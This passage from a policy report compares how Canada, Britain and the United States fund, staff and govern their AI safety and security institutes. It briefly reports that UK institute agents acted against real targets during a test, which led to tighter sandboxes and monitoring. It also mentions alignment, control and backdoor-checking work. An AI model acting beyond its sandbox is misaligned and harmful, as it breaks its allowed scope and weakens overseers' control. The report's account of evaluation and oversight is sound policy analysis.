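Cohere, which builds language models for businesses and governments, signed a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian government in June 2025. According to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*, the company would work with the institute on the practical risks of AI and on stronger safeguards for models. The memorandum also covered AI in government operations and new data centres. BetaKit asked whether the agreement included any funding but got no answer before publication.

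ISED has since cited the memorandum as an example of the institute building partnerships with industry on "AI safety research and testing". No test results seem to have followed, and the institute's website listed none in July 2026, thirteen months after the signing. The only public evaluation of a Cohere model described here is Vector's, which predates the memorandum.

A second memorandum, signed in August 2025, is easy to confuse with the first. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) describes it as a way to explore using AI in the public service and to help Canada sell AI abroad. It includes no promise to test Cohere's models. BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses within government* reported that the agreement was not binding and the government had not yet awarded Cohere any contracts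 under it.

The British government signed its own memorandum with Cohere in June 2025. Such documents can commit the parties to very little. The *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* states that the two sides' work "may include exploring research collaborations" with the UK institute, which requires neither to act.

An evaluation of Cohere would also put ISED in an awkward position, because the department houses the evaluator, funds Cohere and has tried out its technology. ISED's *Strategic Response Fund* is contributing up to C$240 million to Cohere's computing project, 2.4 times everything Canada has promised the institute. ISED's IT staff have tested Cohere's Command R+ in a tool that summarises parliamentary committee meetings. These ties are a good reason to publish any evaluations that take place, though they don't show that anyone has held back a bad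 result.

### What the institute has published itself

In July 2026, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's web page listed one blog post, a memorandum with Australia, and two documents from the International Network, the group of national institutes that Canada helped to found. Canada and Australia led the preparation of one of these documents, a research agenda on AI-generated content. According to ISED, the institute also jointly published some model test results in February 2025 and has contributed to multilingual tests with other countries. These joint exercises are the closest it has come to publishing evaluations.

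The blog post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, appeared on 8 July 2026, almost 20 months after the institute opened. It lists the minimum an evaluator should disclose: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. Nearly all results should also come with a margin of error. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its likely score on similar questions is between 74% and 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

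The post also says that evaluators should not publish instructions for weapons or methods for getting past a model's safeguards. They should also withhold a large part of their question sets, because developers may otherwise train new models on the answers. The institute suggests that impartial organisations, including the national institutes, are well placed to hold and run these private tests.

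This is sensible advice, and AISI described it as "a case for maximum transparency". It is also the best available guide to what Canada might mean by "transparent evaluations" in its June strategy. The institute has not yet published an evaluation of a frontier model, so it has not had to apply the advice to its own work. It may give results to ministers in private, particularly on matters of national security.

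The institute has produced even less on risk monitoring. The research agenda lists questions to study, and an inventory the institute published jointly in February 2025 lists existing risk-assessment tools for evaluators. Neither tracks new capabilities, incidents or misuse over time, and the institute's page lists no regular bulletin or database that does.

### Papers or a testing service?

The Canadian institute has so far produced mainly papers, as is likely for a body that works mainly through research grants. Most of CIFAR's grants last a year, and researchers choose projects that interest them, which doesn't suit testing at short notice. On 2 December 2026, Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had completed the UK institute's simulation of a company network. None of the projects in CIFAR's portfolio would give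 Canada a similar result.

Blaming CIFAR would be unfair because its agreement never required it to run a testing service. Nicolas Papernot, a co-director of the programme, told Lowey that a major aim was to identify risks and evaluate ways of reducing them. The grants fit that aim reasonably well.

The 24 projects are also cheap. Their combined C$4.1 million would pay about 20 technical employees for one year, at C$200,000 each. Canada also has people who are very good at designing tests. *Building safer AI with advanced evaluation methods* (Brooks, 2025) describes MMLU-Pro, a benchmark by Wenhu Chen of the University of Waterloo. It raised the number of possible answers per question from four to ten, so blind guessing would score 10% on average instead of 25%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have used it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also used OSWorld, from Chen's colleague Victor Zhong.

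Both benchmarks existed before CIFAR awarded its first safety grants, so they reflect well on Canada's existing talent more than on the new programme. They also need upkeep that a grant does not pay for. Zhong told Vector that tests which change along with the models take resources and effort to maintain.

Relying on existing organisations also has less obvious drawbacks. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) found that this older programme, which also works through CIFAR and the three national institutes, had helped Canada attract and keep AI researchers. But it found gaps in coordination, and delays of one to two years in key steps towards new computing capacity.

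The arm's-length argument is stronger when it comes to independence from ministers. CIFAR describes its programme as independent, and a minister who wants Canadians to adopt AI would find it harder to suppress a professor's paper than an internal report. The arrangement does not guarantee independence from companies, though, as Vector's link with Cohere shows.

Canada could get a testing service without giving up the grants. *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026) describes a five-person team at Amii that includes two research scientists and an engineer. The team spent 2025 getting organised and is now starting projects on weaknesses in frontier models. Vector already has a set of tests and the code to run them. Paying a team like these to test each major new model, with some private questions added, would cost little relative to Canada's AI budget. It would also give the government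 regular results to compare over time, which none of the 24 grants is designed to provide.

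## How does the United Kingdom fund and staff its AI Security Institute?

The British government employs its own testers and pays for them out of the state research budget. The UK institute had a budget of £66 million for 2025–26 and was then planned to receive £60 million a year until March 2030. In October 2026, the government promised another £120 million. At about C$1.8 to the pound, a single year's £60 million is slightly more than the C$100 million that Canada has promised its institute in total.

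### From a £100 million taskforce to £60 million a year

The institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, received £100 million from Rishi Sunak's government in April 2023 and became the AI Safety Institute that November. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave it £66 million for 2025–26.

In the Spending Review of June 2025, the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute would get £240 million, as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published the annual amounts, which are £60 million a year for four years, starting the year after the £66 million.

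| Announcement | Amount | Years covered |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce, April 2023 | £100 million | Initial investment, with no annual split |
| Annual allocation for 2025–26 | £66 million | One year |
| Spending Review, June 2025 | £240 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30, at £60 million a year |
| Treasury announcement, October 2026 | £120 million | Not stated |

The Spending Review cut the institute's annual budget by 9%. A footnote in the DSIT plans says the money is meant "to maintain current operations", but it may not be enough for that. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025–26, which is 16% less than the institute's budget that year.

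All of these figures are budgets, and actual spending is harder to find. DSIT said its plans were a guide and might not match the final accounts, because it could move money between years and take it away from programmes that underspent or performed poorly. The department's 2025–26 accounts (DSIT, 2026) open with a breakdown of £15.5 billion in spending, which lists items as small as £2 million but has no separate entry for the institute, then a directorate inside the department. The accounts do mention the £240 million, as a budget for later years.

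### The extra £120 million

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced an "additional £120 million investment" in the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement does not specify which years the money covers. If it covers the three years from April 2027 to March 2030, the institute's budget will rise to £100 million a year. If it covers only two years, the budget will double to £120 million a year for those two years, then return to £60 million. The government could also revise the later years' funding in the next spending review, which HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) mentions, though its summary gives no date.

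The £120 million should not all be counted as new money for evaluation, because the institute is also taking on other work. The Treasury wants it to develop technical standards as well as test models. Two weeks earlier, in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), had promised the institute "a significant role" in shaping those standards. In September, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the institute would also supply evidence and expertise for a review of cybersecurity rules.

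Several other new programmes have similar names but separate budgets. The October package includes £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. In September, Narayan listed £115 million from the defence budget for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and another to help the government respond to incidents involving AI agents. The two biosecurity items may overlap. Adding up all three announcements gives £400 million, of which only £120 million is for the institute.

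### The move to the Cabinet Office

DSIT no longer houses the institute. On 22 July 2026, eight days after the department published its accounts, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that he was dividing DSIT's work among other departments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute moved to that office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the government. That is why the Cabinet Office announced the October agreement with Canada in its *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). At the end of November, the institute's website still incorrectly described it as part of DSIT.

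The move puts the institute closer to the prime minister, which should help it to get warnings to the people who can act on them. It also puts the institute in the department that leads on getting the civil service to use AI. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce to pursue growth and "public sector transformation". (This is a new body with no connection to the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023.)

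It also makes the institute's spending harder to track. The published budgets for the years to 2029–30 are DSIT's, but future accounts should be the Cabinet Office's, so anyone comparing plans with spending will have to match figures from two departments. Parliamentary scrutiny is split too. The committee that published a long report on AI safety in November 2026 is responsible for scrutinising the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which does not run the institute.

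### Staff and pay

An older page on AISI's website lists just over 30 technical staff. By July 2026, DSIT put the number at more than 100, and ministers were still using that figure in October. That figure excludes policy, operations and management staff, so total headcount is higher. AISI says its technical staff include "senior alumni" of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. One of the best known is Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI and became the institute's chief technology officer.

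To hire such people, the institute had to pay more than the civil service normally does. Its job adverts in 2025 offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. The top package combined an ordinary civil service salary of £68,770 with a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. The allowance let the institute compete for specialists without changing the pay grades for other civil servants.

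This pay is still far below what a leading AI company offers a senior researcher, but it costs the government surprisingly little. Paying 100 people the top package would cost £14.5 million before pensions and taxes, or 22% of the 2025–26 budget, and £7.6 million of that would be allowances. Cutting the allowances would save about a ninth of the budget, but the institute would probably lose many of the staff its work depends on.

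Pay was only one of the obstacles. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion rules that frustrate specialists, and security checks that can exclude experts from classified work if they have not lived in Britain for long. These checks are a serious problem in a field whose researchers move between countries. There are good reasons to hide candidates' names and ask everyone the same questions, but these rules may make it harder for recruiters to recognise somebody with a rare technical skill.

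The institute got around some of this by piloting "Class Approvals", which GovInsider describes as a quicker way to hire that keeps the usual standards for interviews and oversight. The name suggests that officials approve a whole category of jobs at once, so managers don't need permission for each one. Speed matters because a good candidate with an offer from an AI company is unlikely to wait months for a department to approve a post.

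### Computers, secure systems and Inspect

DSIT published only a single annual budget figure for the institute. If pay takes up only part of that budget, the rest can go on computing, secure systems, contractors and grants. The institute also gets some of its computing from the national AI supercomputers, where the government promised it priority. These now include Isambard-AI, launched at the University of Bristol in July 2025. DSIT has also committed £1 billion to expand this national computing resource twentyfold.

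These supercomputers are most useful for research and for testing models with downloadable weights, which the institute can run itself. A closed model usually stays on its developer's computers, so the institute still needs the developer's permission to test it.

Secure facilities have become more important as models have learned to use tools and work alone for hours. Testers must give an AI agent enough freedom to show what it can do while keeping it away from real systems. After the institute's agents acted against real targets during a test, Narayan told Parliament that the institute was tightening limits on internet access, monitoring tests as they ran and strengthening the "sandboxes" that isolate models from other systems. He said that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this and similar incidents at AI companies. These protections need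 staff and equipment, but DSIT had set the £60 million budget before the incident, assuming the institute would carry on as it was.

The institute also writes software, and its best-known product is Inspect, a free, open-source program for running evaluations, released in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a method for attempting them, and a scorer that grades the results. For a hacking test, the tasks might be 40 computers with known flaws, and the method might give the model a command line and let it work until it succeeds or runs out of tokens. The scorer would then check whether the model had retrieved a secret file from each computer.

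Keeping the parts separate makes a test easy to repeat. When a new model comes out, testers can run the same tasks and scoring without rebuilding anything, and they can change the method to see whether better tools improve the result. Other organisations can reuse the tests as well. Canada's Vector Institute used a collection of tests built for Inspect to study 11 models, so British spending lowered the cost of a Canadian evaluation. DSIT, describing its own institute's work, calls Inspect "an international reference point", and Vector's study is an example of that outside use.

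### Testing, research and grants

On its website, AISI divides its technical work into monitoring AI development, evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and researching solutions. The research covers safeguards against misuse, alignment (getting models to act as people intend) and control (limiting the damage if they don't). Other staff work with developers, brief policymakers and share findings with allied governments.

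Because testers and researchers work in one organisation, someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards can ask a colleague to work on a fix, and a new research method can go straight into the next test. This probably helps with recruitment too, since many researchers would not want a job that only involved running standard tests on other people's models. The disadvantage is that testing and research need the same people. Staff can be forced to leave a long project to test a model before its release, or a popular research project can leave too few of them for routine tests.

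Grants take a much smaller share than in Canada, where more than half of its institute's first C$50 million went to CIFAR. AISI says it has put more than £15 million into grants. That total covers several schemes and probably more than one year, while AISI's budget for 2025–26 alone is £66 million. One of the schemes, the Challenge Fund, has £5 million for work on problems such as preventing AI misuse and protecting critical systems from failure, according to the UK government. Each project can receive up to £200,000, so the fund can support at least 25 projects.

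DSIT reported that by the end of March 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These figures cannot be used to calculate a cost per model, because the same staff also did the research, advised ministers and wrote the software.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. The announcement came three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration at an international AI summit in Paris.

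The government also said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said he was deeply concerned that the remit no longer covered bias. He warned that a narrower approach could fail to address a range of harms to people and society. For example, an AI tool that ranks job applicants unfairly may harm many people without threatening national security.

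Kyle answered that the institute's work would not change and that the new focus would protect citizens from people who wanted to use AI against them. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

Hogarth's account fits the institute's early emphasis on cyberattacks and weapons, but the claim that nothing would change is hard to reconcile with the founding paper of 2023, which included biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects for evaluation. The critics were therefore right that the government had dropped these subjects, even if the institute had done little work on them.

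The change did not end research on longer-term dangers, such as losing control of an AI system. The institute still studies alignment and control, and in September 2026 Narayan described its purpose as including work with developers on both "security and alignment". The narrower remit may have protected this research by giving ministers a national security reason to pay for it. But it also leaves Britain's best-funded team of AI testers with no mandate to look for discrimination, and the regulators responsible for tackling it have fewer specialists. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* found that many regulators lacked the resources, powers and technical expertise to deal adequately with bias in algorithms.

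### How Britain built it so quickly

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing major models about a year after it was announced, while most new public bodies take years to set up. AISI credits its speed to a "unique structure within the government" that lets it work like a start-up.

Some people had thought this would require a new law. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the think tank's case for a public AI laboratory with freedoms like those of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state research funder that Parliament created by statute. The think tank wanted the laboratory to have a technical leader and freedom from bureaucracy, and predicted that a "business-as-usual public lab" would fail.

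The UK institute got several of these advantages without a statute, because ministers wanted it to succeed. Sunak made it a personal project and announced it around an international summit, which gave officials a deadline. Higher pay and faster hiring followed. The institute kept its links to the top of government after Sunak left office. Until September 2026, Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Narayan now attends cabinet.

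Political support of this kind is unusually valuable to a testing body because developers have more reason to cooperate with an institute that has the prime minister's attention, and good researchers have more reason to join it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November 2026 report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth*, found that the institute's work had depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and that both needed protection.

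### What a minister can take away

The institute has no statutory basis, so ministers can rename it, narrow its remit or move it to another department without legislation. They renamed it and narrowed its remit in February 2025, and moved it in July 2026. None of these changes stopped its work, but a less sympathetic government could also merge it into another body or close it without legislation.

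The government had planned to give the institute more independence. Media reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute said that a bill on AI safety would make it an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. In June 2025, Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025) still described the £240 million as money for the institute "as it separates from the government". Thirteen months later, the government moved it to the Cabinet Office instead. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

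The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn the institute into a regulator that can enforce safety standards, which would be a much bigger step than putting it on a statutory footing. Parliament could pass a law that protects the institute's existence and independence without giving it any power over companies. Parliament could also give ministers or another regulator the power to demand access to models, and leave the institute as their technical adviser. If the institute itself became a regulator, companies might share less with it informally.

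A statute would not guarantee funding either, since bodies created by law also depend on spending rounds. ARIA, which has a statutory basis, has done much better than the institute in the current round, with a planned budget that rises from £184 million in 2025–26 to £400 million in 2029–30. Its legal status may have helped, but ministers also regard it as an investment in economic growth, and DSIT said it would look for chances to increase ARIA's funding further.

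The institute's budget, by contrast, has changed direction twice in less than two years, with a cut in the Spending Review and then a promise of £120 million. The increase shows that an institute inside government can get more money quickly when ministers are worried. But these changes also make long-term planning difficult. A researcher with an offer from an AI company will want to know whether a job at the institute will still exist in 2030, and a secure testing facility takes years to justify its cost.

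The institute depends on a few people as well as on ministers. Adam Beaumont was its director in December 2025, according to AISI. By November 2026 it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in that role. Leung gave up both her full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay on as vice-chair and as a security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The government had not yet chosen a new AI adviser for the prime minister, so for the time being the institute had lost its most direct personal link to Downing Street.

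## How does the United States fund evaluation within its standards agency?

The United States tests AI models in a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets measurement standards and has no regulatory role. Congress allowed the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and a loan brought its budget to about $15 million, roughly a sixth of what Britain gives its institute. President Trump's administration has asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, but Congress was still negotiating that year's budget in November 2026.

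### Why a measurement agency tests AI

NIST is part of the Commerce Department. Its mission is to promote innovation and industrial competitiveness through better measurement and standards, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Model evaluation fits this mission well because it raises problems that measurement scientists also face in other fields. For example, anyone comparing two models' scores on hacking tests needs to know whether the tests were equivalent and how large the margin of error is.

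Companies may also talk more freely to an agency that cannot fine them. The centre signed testing agreements with three developers in May 2026, and Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance called it the right place for this work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). His group represents software companies, which have reason to prefer a tester without enforcement powers.

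The arrangement leaves the centre with little influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. Commerce also exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with a tester's job of finding faults in a growing industry's products. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, State or War (formerly Defense).

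### How the centre came to have $10 million

The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023, before Congress had voted any money for it, so NIST had to start it with existing resources. The fiscal 2024 budget then provided about $10 million, and fiscal 2025 kept the same level, according to *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by the company Granted AI.

The fiscal 2026 figure has better support because Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement that congressional negotiators issued with the bill. Under that statement, NIST must spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and may use "up to" $10 million of its money to expand that work through the centre. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could give the centre less without departing from the statement.

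The White House asked for a $325 million cut to NIST for fiscal 2026, but a House panel instead proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported.

The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. Transformer reports that the loan covers two years, which gives the centre an extra $5 million a year. NIST's accounts for 2025 include a $4.3 million transfer for IT modernisation from the General Services Administration, which manages the fund. The transfer could be part of the loan, but NIST doesn't link it to the centre.

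| Fiscal year | Amount for the centre | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | About $10 million a year | Voted, according to Granted AI |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Voted |
| 2026, with half the loan | About $15 million | Transformer's estimate |
| 2027 | $27 million | Requested by the administration |
| 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | In a bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 |

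US fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026. A temporary funding law expires on 11 December 2026, and funding levels and safeguards on how the administration uses the money remain unsettled, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026). Such laws normally hold agencies to roughly the previous year's rate, so the centre can't count on the larger sum yet.

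### What the administration wants to buy

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $27 million for the centre. This consists of a base of $11 million, slightly above the ceiling that Congress set for 2026, and an increase of $16 million. Of the increase, $11 million is for rapid tests of American and foreign models and $5 million is for research and published evaluations. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million, apparently because it also counts an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work as part of the centre's funding.

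The increase would pay for 34 new posts, including five for AI evaluation scientists and two for specialists in offensive cyber operations. NIST expects to fill them gradually, so it budgets for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year. Pay and benefits for those 25 come to about $5.1 million ($203,000 each), less than a third of the increase. Most of the rest would go to research contracts, equipment and other services.

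NIST's salaries are not high for this field. It budgets $143,913 for a specialist at one grade and $169,279 at the next, while the UK institute has advertised packages of up to £145,000, or about $190,000. NIST also competes for staff with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in the same country.

NIST also set a target for the centre to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money, compared with four without it. By 2029, the figures would be twelve with the money and five without it. That works out at $4 million per additional report, though the money also pays for research and unpublished tests.

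The centre is a rare exception to the cuts in the request, which would reduce NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About two-thirds of the reduction is money that Congress had directed to particular projects, but excluding that money, the budget would still shrink by 28%. AI is the only programme for which NIST proposes an increase beyond inflation.

Some of the cuts affect subjects that the centre needs. NIST's biotechnology budget would fall from $57 million to $38 million, and its cybersecurity and privacy budget from $88 million to $85 million. Much of the biotechnology work is about manufacturing, so not all of that cut would reduce evaluation capacity. Still, a testing unit that relies on colleagues elsewhere in the agency loses some support when their contracts and equipment are cut.

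The House has been less severe with NIST as a whole, but its bill would give the agency's research programmes about $725 million, excluding local projects, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. That is $119 million less than in 2026 and slightly less than the administration requested. If Congress accepts the House figure and gives the centre its full increase, the money will have to come from other NIST research.

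### Staff, departures and old buildings

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, shortly after Trump took office. Authorised posts in NIST's research programmes fell by 8%, from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in the 2026 budget. In 2025, staff filled the equivalent of only 2,218 full-time posts.

NIST's AI work did better, with authorised posts rising from 81 to 93 between the two years, although the agency had the equivalent of only 67 full-time AI staff in 2025. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so they overstate the centre's own staffing and could hide departures from it. According to Transformer, the UK institute has more than three times the centre's staff. If that comparison counts only technical employees, of whom the UK institute has just over 100, the centre has roughly 30.

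At NIST's cost of $203,000 per person, 30 people would use about $6 million of a $10 million appropriation, leaving about $4 million for computing, contractors and secure systems. This may be why the technology loan matters so much to a small unit.

Unfilled posts also help explain why appropriated money can go unspent. Congress appropriated $51 million for NIST's AI work in 2025, but NIST committed only $38.2 million through contracts and other obligations. It planned to commit $70 million in 2026, more than that year's $56 million appropriation, because it could carry money over.

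The agency's buildings need attention too. NIST requested $87.8 million for its facilities in 2027, down from $128 million for maintenance and major repairs in 2026. According to Gates and Szakal, $53.8 million of the request would cover annual operating costs. The rest would fund projects such as roof repairs, waterproofing a radiation laboratory, new lifts and emergency repairs. Problems such as leaking roofs affect physics research more than AI testing, but NIST will find it harder to build secure rooms for AI testing while it catches up on basic maintenance.

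### A new name and a new mandate

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. His department made it industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI. The centre would also lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign models, including checking them for backdoors.

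Despite its new name, the centre continued to test and study frontier models as it had under Biden, two people familiar with it told Transformer. It also kept some well-known experts, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led alignment work at OpenAI.

The change is clearer in how the administration wants to use the results. NIST says in its budget request that expanding the centre will advance America's "technological and marketplace dominance", and the centre has published comparisons of Chinese and American models. The $5 million for research and publication is also meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". Measuring a model's political values and testing whether it can break into a network are different jobs, and a small team has to choose between them.

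### The centre loses ground in 2026

In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's head. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May, the Commerce Department took down a web page about the new testing agreements without explaining why. (Chris Fall was leading the centre by July.)

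The administration then told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, according to press reports in June. Two months earlier, it had asked Congress for money to publish twice as many. In a letter on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, who supports the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure, asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

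The centre and the UK institute published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July, so the ban either did not last or had exceptions. This does not show whether the centre is allowed to publish unfavourable results about an American model.

Meanwhile, Trump had given much of the testing of cyber capabilities to other agencies. In an order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The test would set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. The order requires the three agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST, about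 the process, but it doesn't mention the centre.

The three agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The order rules out mandatory licensing and lets developers choose whether to give early access, but the NSA can test any model it can obtain. Breaking Defense's (2026) report that companies could not opt out of the NSA's oversight is therefore only partly true.

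The White House completed the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026). Transformer had earlier noted reports that the centre would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, in which case the centre's influence will depend on unpublished rules.

The order provided no money, and its general provisions make the work subject to congressional appropriations. Lawmakers and the administration proposed several funding increases for the centre in 2026, but the $27 million request dates from April, so it was not a response to the summer's security incidents.

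### Borrowed experts

With $10 million, the institute could not employ its own specialists in every kind of weapon, so in November 2024 it created a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The taskforce included the Defense Department and its NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Under the 2025 mandate, the centre must still work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on evaluations.

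If the centre had to employ ten borrowed experts itself, it would spend about $2 million a year, a fifth of its appropriation. It also could not replace some of them with money alone. A nuclear weapons scientist, for example, can recognise that a model's answer contains a dangerous secret, and a Commerce Department office has no obvious way to train such a person.

The staffing request suggests that the centre will keep depending on outsiders. It mentions chemical and biological threats, but none of the 34 job titles is for a biologist or a chemist. Some of the research scientists may have that background, and the centre already has a contract with the nonprofit SecureBio for biological evaluations.

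As in Canada, however, borrowed staff may not be available at short notice, and their home agency also decides what is secret. If an NSA specialist found that a model could exploit a flaw that the agency knew about but had not disclosed, the finding might be very useful to the government. But the centre could not publish it, so a hospital choosing AI software would never see it.

The institute chaired the taskforce, and security agencies were members. Under the June order, security agencies run the classified process and consult the centre's parent agency, among other bodies.

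The NSA's role is partly justified because it knows far more about cyberattacks than NIST does, but outsiders cannot check its judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. This slightly overstates the NSA's role, since the Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the test, but all three are government agencies and the test is secret.

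The federation suggested using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff, and their contracts limit work for other clients, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which the public could judge while dangerous test details stayed secret. However, the centres depend on the Defense Department for much of their work and are not fully independent of the government.

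### Executive order or statute?

The executive branch created the centre, and its main responsibilities are not set out in law. The Biden administration could therefore set it up before Congress had funded it, and the Trump administration could change its mandate without waiting for a bill. A law written in 2023 might also have fixed priorities that now look dated, or given the institute a name and purpose that the next president wanted to abolish.

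The centre has already survived a change of government without a statute by becoming useful to the new administration, but that is a weak guarantee that it will survive the next change.

A House bill, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would make the centre's position more secure. The House Science Committee voted unanimously for it on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping its initials. The centre would evaluate security risks and continue to work with companies voluntarily, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

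The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which is $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027. An authorisation permits Congress to vote money later but does not provide any. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer reports that a House rule had also limited the bill to $20 million.

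Obernolte withdrew a second amendment, which would have removed a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The cap may matter as much as the budget, because extra money is of limited use to a testing team that can't recruit.

A statute would make it harder for a president to close the centre, which might help it to recruit. It would not necessarily have prevented the setbacks of 2026, because a president could still remove a director or keep a report secret unless Congress restricted those powers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let the centre do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

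The bill also orders a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and have more authority. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, that would make both changes. The centre would get $100 million, stay in the Commerce Department but outside NIST, and license the private auditors that frontier developers would have to hire. Developers would not have to follow the auditors' advice. By July, the draft had little chance of passing in the current Congress, mainly because most Democrats opposed its provision to override many state AI laws.

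## How do the European Union and other governments pay for evaluation?

Most governments that evaluate AI models spend far less on it than Britain does, and several publish no clear figure. The European Union's regulator hires contractors. Singapore, South Korea and Japan have put small institutes inside a university or an existing agency, while France, India and China divide the work among existing organisations. Australia has set up a new institute in a government department. Germany also wants an institute, but has started with staff from two existing agencies.

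### A regulator that hires its testers

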